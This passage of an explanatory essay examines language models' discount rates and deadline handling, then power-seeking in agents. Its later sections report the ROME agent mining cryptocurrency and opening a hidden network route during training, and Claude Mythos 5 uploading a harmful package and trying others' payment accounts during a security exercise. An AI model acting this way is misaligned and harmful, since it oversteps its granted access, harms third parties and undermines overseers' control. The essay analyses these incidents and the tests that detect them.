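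The two explanations predict different rates for longer delays. Suppose the model charges a flat $1.33 for any wait, however long, and 9% a year on top of that. Alternatively, suppose it uses the usual hyperbolic formula, with k chosen to match its rate for one month:

| Delay | Measured rate | Flat charge plus 9% a year | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24.8% | 24.7% | 24.8% |
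| 6 months | 12.4% | 11.5% | 23.6% |
| 1 year | 12.0% | 10.2% | 22.4% |
| 5 years | 9.0% | 9.2% | 16.2% |

The flat charge fits this model much better, although it has two adjustable numbers and the hyperbolic formula has only one. The difference would matter for large sums, because a charge of $1.33 is trivial next to a million dollars, whereas a hyperbolic agent discounts a million dollars by the same proportion as a hundred.

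### Patient on a questionnaire, erratic up close

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience in people. It consists of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later, with delays of days or months. The answers give an estimate of k in the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay in days. A reward loses half its value after 1/k days:

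| Who answered | k | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| People with heroin addiction | 0.025 | 40 |
| People in the comparison group | 0.013 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are small models, with about four and eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers). All four models look far more patient than people. But 625 days is less than two years, and the same loss of value took 6 to 13 years for the Claude models in *EconEvals*. A flat charge for waiting might explain part of this gap, because it matters more when sums are small and delays are short.

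Rios-Sialer and colleagues then looked for the size of later payment at which each of the two Qwen models switched between choosing the immediate payment and the later one. For each question, they narrowed down this amount by repeatedly halving the range of possible later payments, which was capped at 20 times the immediate payment. This method gave a median k of 0.018 for Qwen3-4B, which made the model seem slightly less patient than a person. The earlier estimate had made it seem five times as patient.

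Qwen3-4B was less likely to switch to a larger, later payment when it wrote out its reasoning first. Without reasoning, it had a switching point, an amount large enough to make it choose the later payment, on 26 of the 27 questions. With reasoning, it had one on only 10, and it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today on the grounds that the $31 would be available immediately. In another run, the model played a person with a heroin addiction and chose between $47 today and a larger amount in 160 days. It refused $924 and accepted $925, but its written reasoning argued for the $47 both times, so the reasoning does not explain the choice in cases like this.

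Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found a different irregularity in Qwen3-4B in *Sparks of Rationality*, even though they let the model reason before answering. They varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting, and estimated how much extra made the model equally likely to wait or to take the smaller payment sooner. This amount was lower for longer delays. An agent like this might demand 10% extra to wait a week but accept 5% to wait a year, which no ordinary discount rate could produce. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern, though it hardly discounted short delays.

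Small models show the worst irregularities, and the large models in *EconEvals* were fairly consistent. However, nobody seems to have tested the large models with the same search for switching points, so their rates could be steady partly because the test was easier.

### Whether a model notices a deadline

Even a perfectly patient agent can have no use for a reward that comes too late. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this on 30 models with 960 prompts each. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts gave a time limit for the decision. If the limit is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time.

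| Model | 1-year limit | 2-year limit | 5-year limit | 10-year limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 82% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47% | 50% | 53% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 100% | 88% |

The figures show how often each model chose the ten-year payment. A model that takes the limit into account should score 0% in the first three columns, but most scored higher. In those columns, Qwen3-4B usually chose the payment even though the money would arrive years too late. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version that answers without reasoning first, chose it about half the time because it almost always picked whichever option came first in the list.

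Several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and those in the last two rows, made the right choice 95% to 100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models don't work out which payment can arrive in time, and instead take the earlier one whenever the limit is under ten years. But the later payment arrives after exactly ten years, so a model that did work it out would give the same answers. Moving the later payment to year seven would distinguish between the two explanations.

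The smaller Claude models provide better evidence of a rule of thumb. When the limit was 20 or 50 years, both payments arrived in time and the later one was at least five times as large, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often chose based on the order of the options. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the larger payment at least 97% of the time.

The order of the options also affected how patient some models appeared when there was no limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year payment every time that option came second, but only 23% of the time when it came first. Its average of 62% therefore mostly reflects a tendency to choose the second option rather than mild patience.

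GPT-5.4's choices depended more on the amount. With no limit, it always waited for $300,000, but when the alternative was $100,000, it took the $20,000 in three of every eight cases. Waiting another nine and a half years for five times as much money is a return of about 17% a year. An agent that consistently applied any of the overall rates in *EconEvals* would always wait.

Most models stayed within the limit more often when the prompt described a committee's decision than when it described a personal choice. Some models' answers changed by more than 20 percentage points across eight such descriptions. A model's patience can therefore vary a lot with the situation, even if it stays stable when only the user's name changes.

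### Changing a model's patience from inside

A language model processes text in successive layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that affect its choices about time. In one method, they copied numbers from a run with one time limit into a run with a different limit and checked whether the answer changed. Several methods pointed to the second half of the network, especially one component in layer 24.

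They then found a pattern in these numbers that separates long-term from short-term answers, and added it to the model's calculations as it ran. Adding it at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and subtracting it lowered them. In open-ended answers, the model shifted between dealing with immediate problems and planning strategy. Stronger changes to the calculations made its writing worse.

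The model's preference could be read most accurately at layer 26 (99%), but intervening there had much less effect than at layers 19 to 22. Being able to detect how patient an agent is therefore doesn't guarantee being able to control its patience.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues call their evidence for this kind of control suggestive, and it comes from forced choices and short texts in one small model. If the method worked on capable agents, an operator could set an agent's patience to suit each job. The operator might have a reason to make an impatient agent more patient, even though an agent with a constant discount rate would have no reason to make that change itself.

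### Whose patience the tests measure

A model's choice about a user's money may be very weak evidence of the model's own patience. If the user can earn 5% a year on savings, $100 now will grow to about $105 in a year, so a good adviser, whether patient or impatient, should recommend waiting only for more than that. If the user owes money on a credit card at 20%, the later payment should be at least $122. The prompts in *EconEvals* don't mention the user's savings or debts, so a model with a discount rate of 5% may just be guessing at a typical interest rate.

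*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) quotes a chatbot that was asked when to accept a little less than 20 cents sooner instead of waiting for the full amount. Its stated explanation was that it had no use for money and had estimated how an ordinary, impatient person would choose. That is plausible, but a model can invent such an explanation after answering, and Qwen3-4B's reasoning sometimes contradicted its answer.

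A model may not have a single discount rate, because the rate can change with the person it plays. In the questionnaire, both Qwen models became about 1.6 times as impatient when they played a person with a heroin addiction. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned aloud in the same role, it usually chose to wait, and sometimes explained that patience would help its recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had the same amount at once.

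The measured rates are still useful for predicting what a model will do with someone else's money. Fish and colleagues note that users often can't specify all their preferences, and that a model may follow its own tendencies when its instructions don't cover a decision. They leave open whether a model would apply the same interest rate to other kinds of decision. An agent managing a pension fund could do a lot of damage by applying a rate of 25%, whether or not it had goals of its own.

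To test a model's own patience, researchers would have to use something the model was trying to achieve. They could give an agent a fixed amount of computing time for a long project and see whether it used the time early or saved some for later. Even then, the agent might only be copying how people usually run projects. The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, so the results may not hold for later ones.

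### Who sets the speed of an agent

How fast a deployed model works depends mostly on choices people make. Its operator chooses the chips, and a user or a company's software controls when it runs. It does nothing between calls. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a system for training and running agents in which operators can stop an agent's working environment at any time and save its state for later. This resembles the pause an uploaded mind might use to skip a long wait, except that the agent doesn't choose when it happens.

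The caller often also chooses how much a model thinks. *EconEvals* (Fish and colleagues) kept each developer's default settings, so OpenAI's reasoning models ran at "medium" effort, the Claude models ran without extended thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted its thinking to the question. These differences make comparisons between companies less certain, because reasoning considerably changed the choices of the small Qwen models.

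When a developer sells the same model at several speeds, the price of speed is the extra charge divided by the time saved. Suppose, with invented prices, that a job takes an hour and costs $2 at the standard speed. A fast service does it in 20 minutes for $6, and a delayed service finishes it within a day for $1. The fast service costs $4 more than the standard one and saves 40 minutes, which works out to $6 per hour saved. The standard service costs $1 more than the delayed one and saves up to 23 hours, or about 4 cents per hour if it saves all 23. A developer could afford the low price for delayed work by running those jobs when its chips would otherwise be idle.

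At these prices, three times the speed costs three times as much, as Hanson expects for uploaded minds. But an uploaded mind would spend its own money, so its choice would show how much it valued speed. With today's models the customer pays, so a company's decision to buy the fast service shows only how much the company values speed.

An agent controls how many steps it takes before it finishes or gives up. It can also try to obtain resources that nobody gave it.

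### Resources that nobody asked for

Any agent needs some resources to do its job, so researchers have to decide how much is too much. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which studies simulated communities of language models, counts an action as power-seeking if its main aim is to gain more control, influence or resources than the agent needs to survive in the short term. Attacking a neighbour is therefore power-seeking if the agent already has plenty, but self-preservation if it attacks to avoid starving. For an agent at work, a similar distinction is between what the task requires and anything beyond that.

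*SysAdmin* (2026) tested whether models with access to a computer system would cross such a line. It found no substantial power-seeking across 2,800 completed tasks. Another language model judged the results, and human reviewers rejected 11 of the cases it flagged. To check that the judge could recognize power-seeking, the researchers also explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and resist being stopped. The judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

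That check shows that the judge detects open power-seeking, but a model following such instructions has no reason to be subtle. The test could also miss rare events. If an agent seized resources in one task out of 10,000, a test of 2,800 tasks would have about a 76% chance of including no such case.

Training runs can include far more attempts than a test, and the best-known case of an agent acquiring resources without being asked comes from a training run. *Let It Flow*, the developers' report on a software-engineering agent called ROME, describes how a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but their records showed that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. It had used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case it had opened a hidden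 route from the company's cloud to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require them.

Money and a way out of a restricted system are the kinds of thing that Bostrom and Omohundro expected agents with many different goals to want. ROME's developers call its behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. But a resource is instrumental only if the agent wants it for something, and they don't identify anything that ROME meant to do with the coins. Mining also took computing power away from training and did nothing to complete the tasks.

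The goal-driven explanation is harder to accept because cryptocurrency is useful only to an agent that expects to spend it later. If ROME cared only about finishing its current exercise, the coins would be worthless to it. Deliberate mining would therefore suggest a plan that extended beyond the exercise, and no such plan has been reported. ROME may instead have been trying out commands it had seen in its training text, some of which involved mining. Its written reasoning from those episodes, and any attempt to spend the coins, would help decide between the explanations.

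The developers responded by adding training examples in which an agent meets a security risk during ordinary work and handles it safely. ROME's behaviour, whatever its cause, shows that a company can't assume an agent will use only the resources the company gives it.

### An agent that did not know when to stop

An agent can also take resources because it persists in trying to finish a task. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. In each case, a model had to find a hidden piece of information as part of a security exercise. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

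In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software library. It needed an account to do this, the account required an email address, and getting an email address seemed to require a phone number. The model looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment accounts to buy a phone number. When this failed, it found a free email service and continued the exercise.

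The model sought money in this incident only to buy one thing for one task. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had a goal beyond the assigned exercise, cooperated with other agents or tried to hide what had happened. It blames recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

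The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so this recklessness came from how far the models would go to finish a task rather than from impatience. A task with no permitted solution makes the problem worse. Gathering resources first normally makes sense only if it shortens the whole job, but when an agent can't finish with what it has, any detour that might work seems worthwhile. An agent avoids this only if it cares about the harm done along the way or is willing to report failure.

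Training can affect that willingness. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, and trained one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. The company doubted the quality of these tasks and had some weak evidence that they made a model lazy. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later comparison, the released model averaged 4.1 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, while a version trained with more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8.

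Newer models behaved better in a simulated copy of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

People should respond differently to a reckless agent than to one with a lasting desire for resources. A reckless agent is dangerous while it has a task it can't complete, so developers can reduce the danger by setting clear limits and rewarding it for stopping. An agent that wanted resources for its own future use would still want them after the task was over, and might behave well until it had a good chance of keeping them. The incidents fit recklessness much better, since Mythos 5 didn't try to hide its actions or build up a reserve.

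That judgement comes mainly from Anthropic, which built the models. The company also admits that its first report, in July, relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR will be able to question employees and examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.
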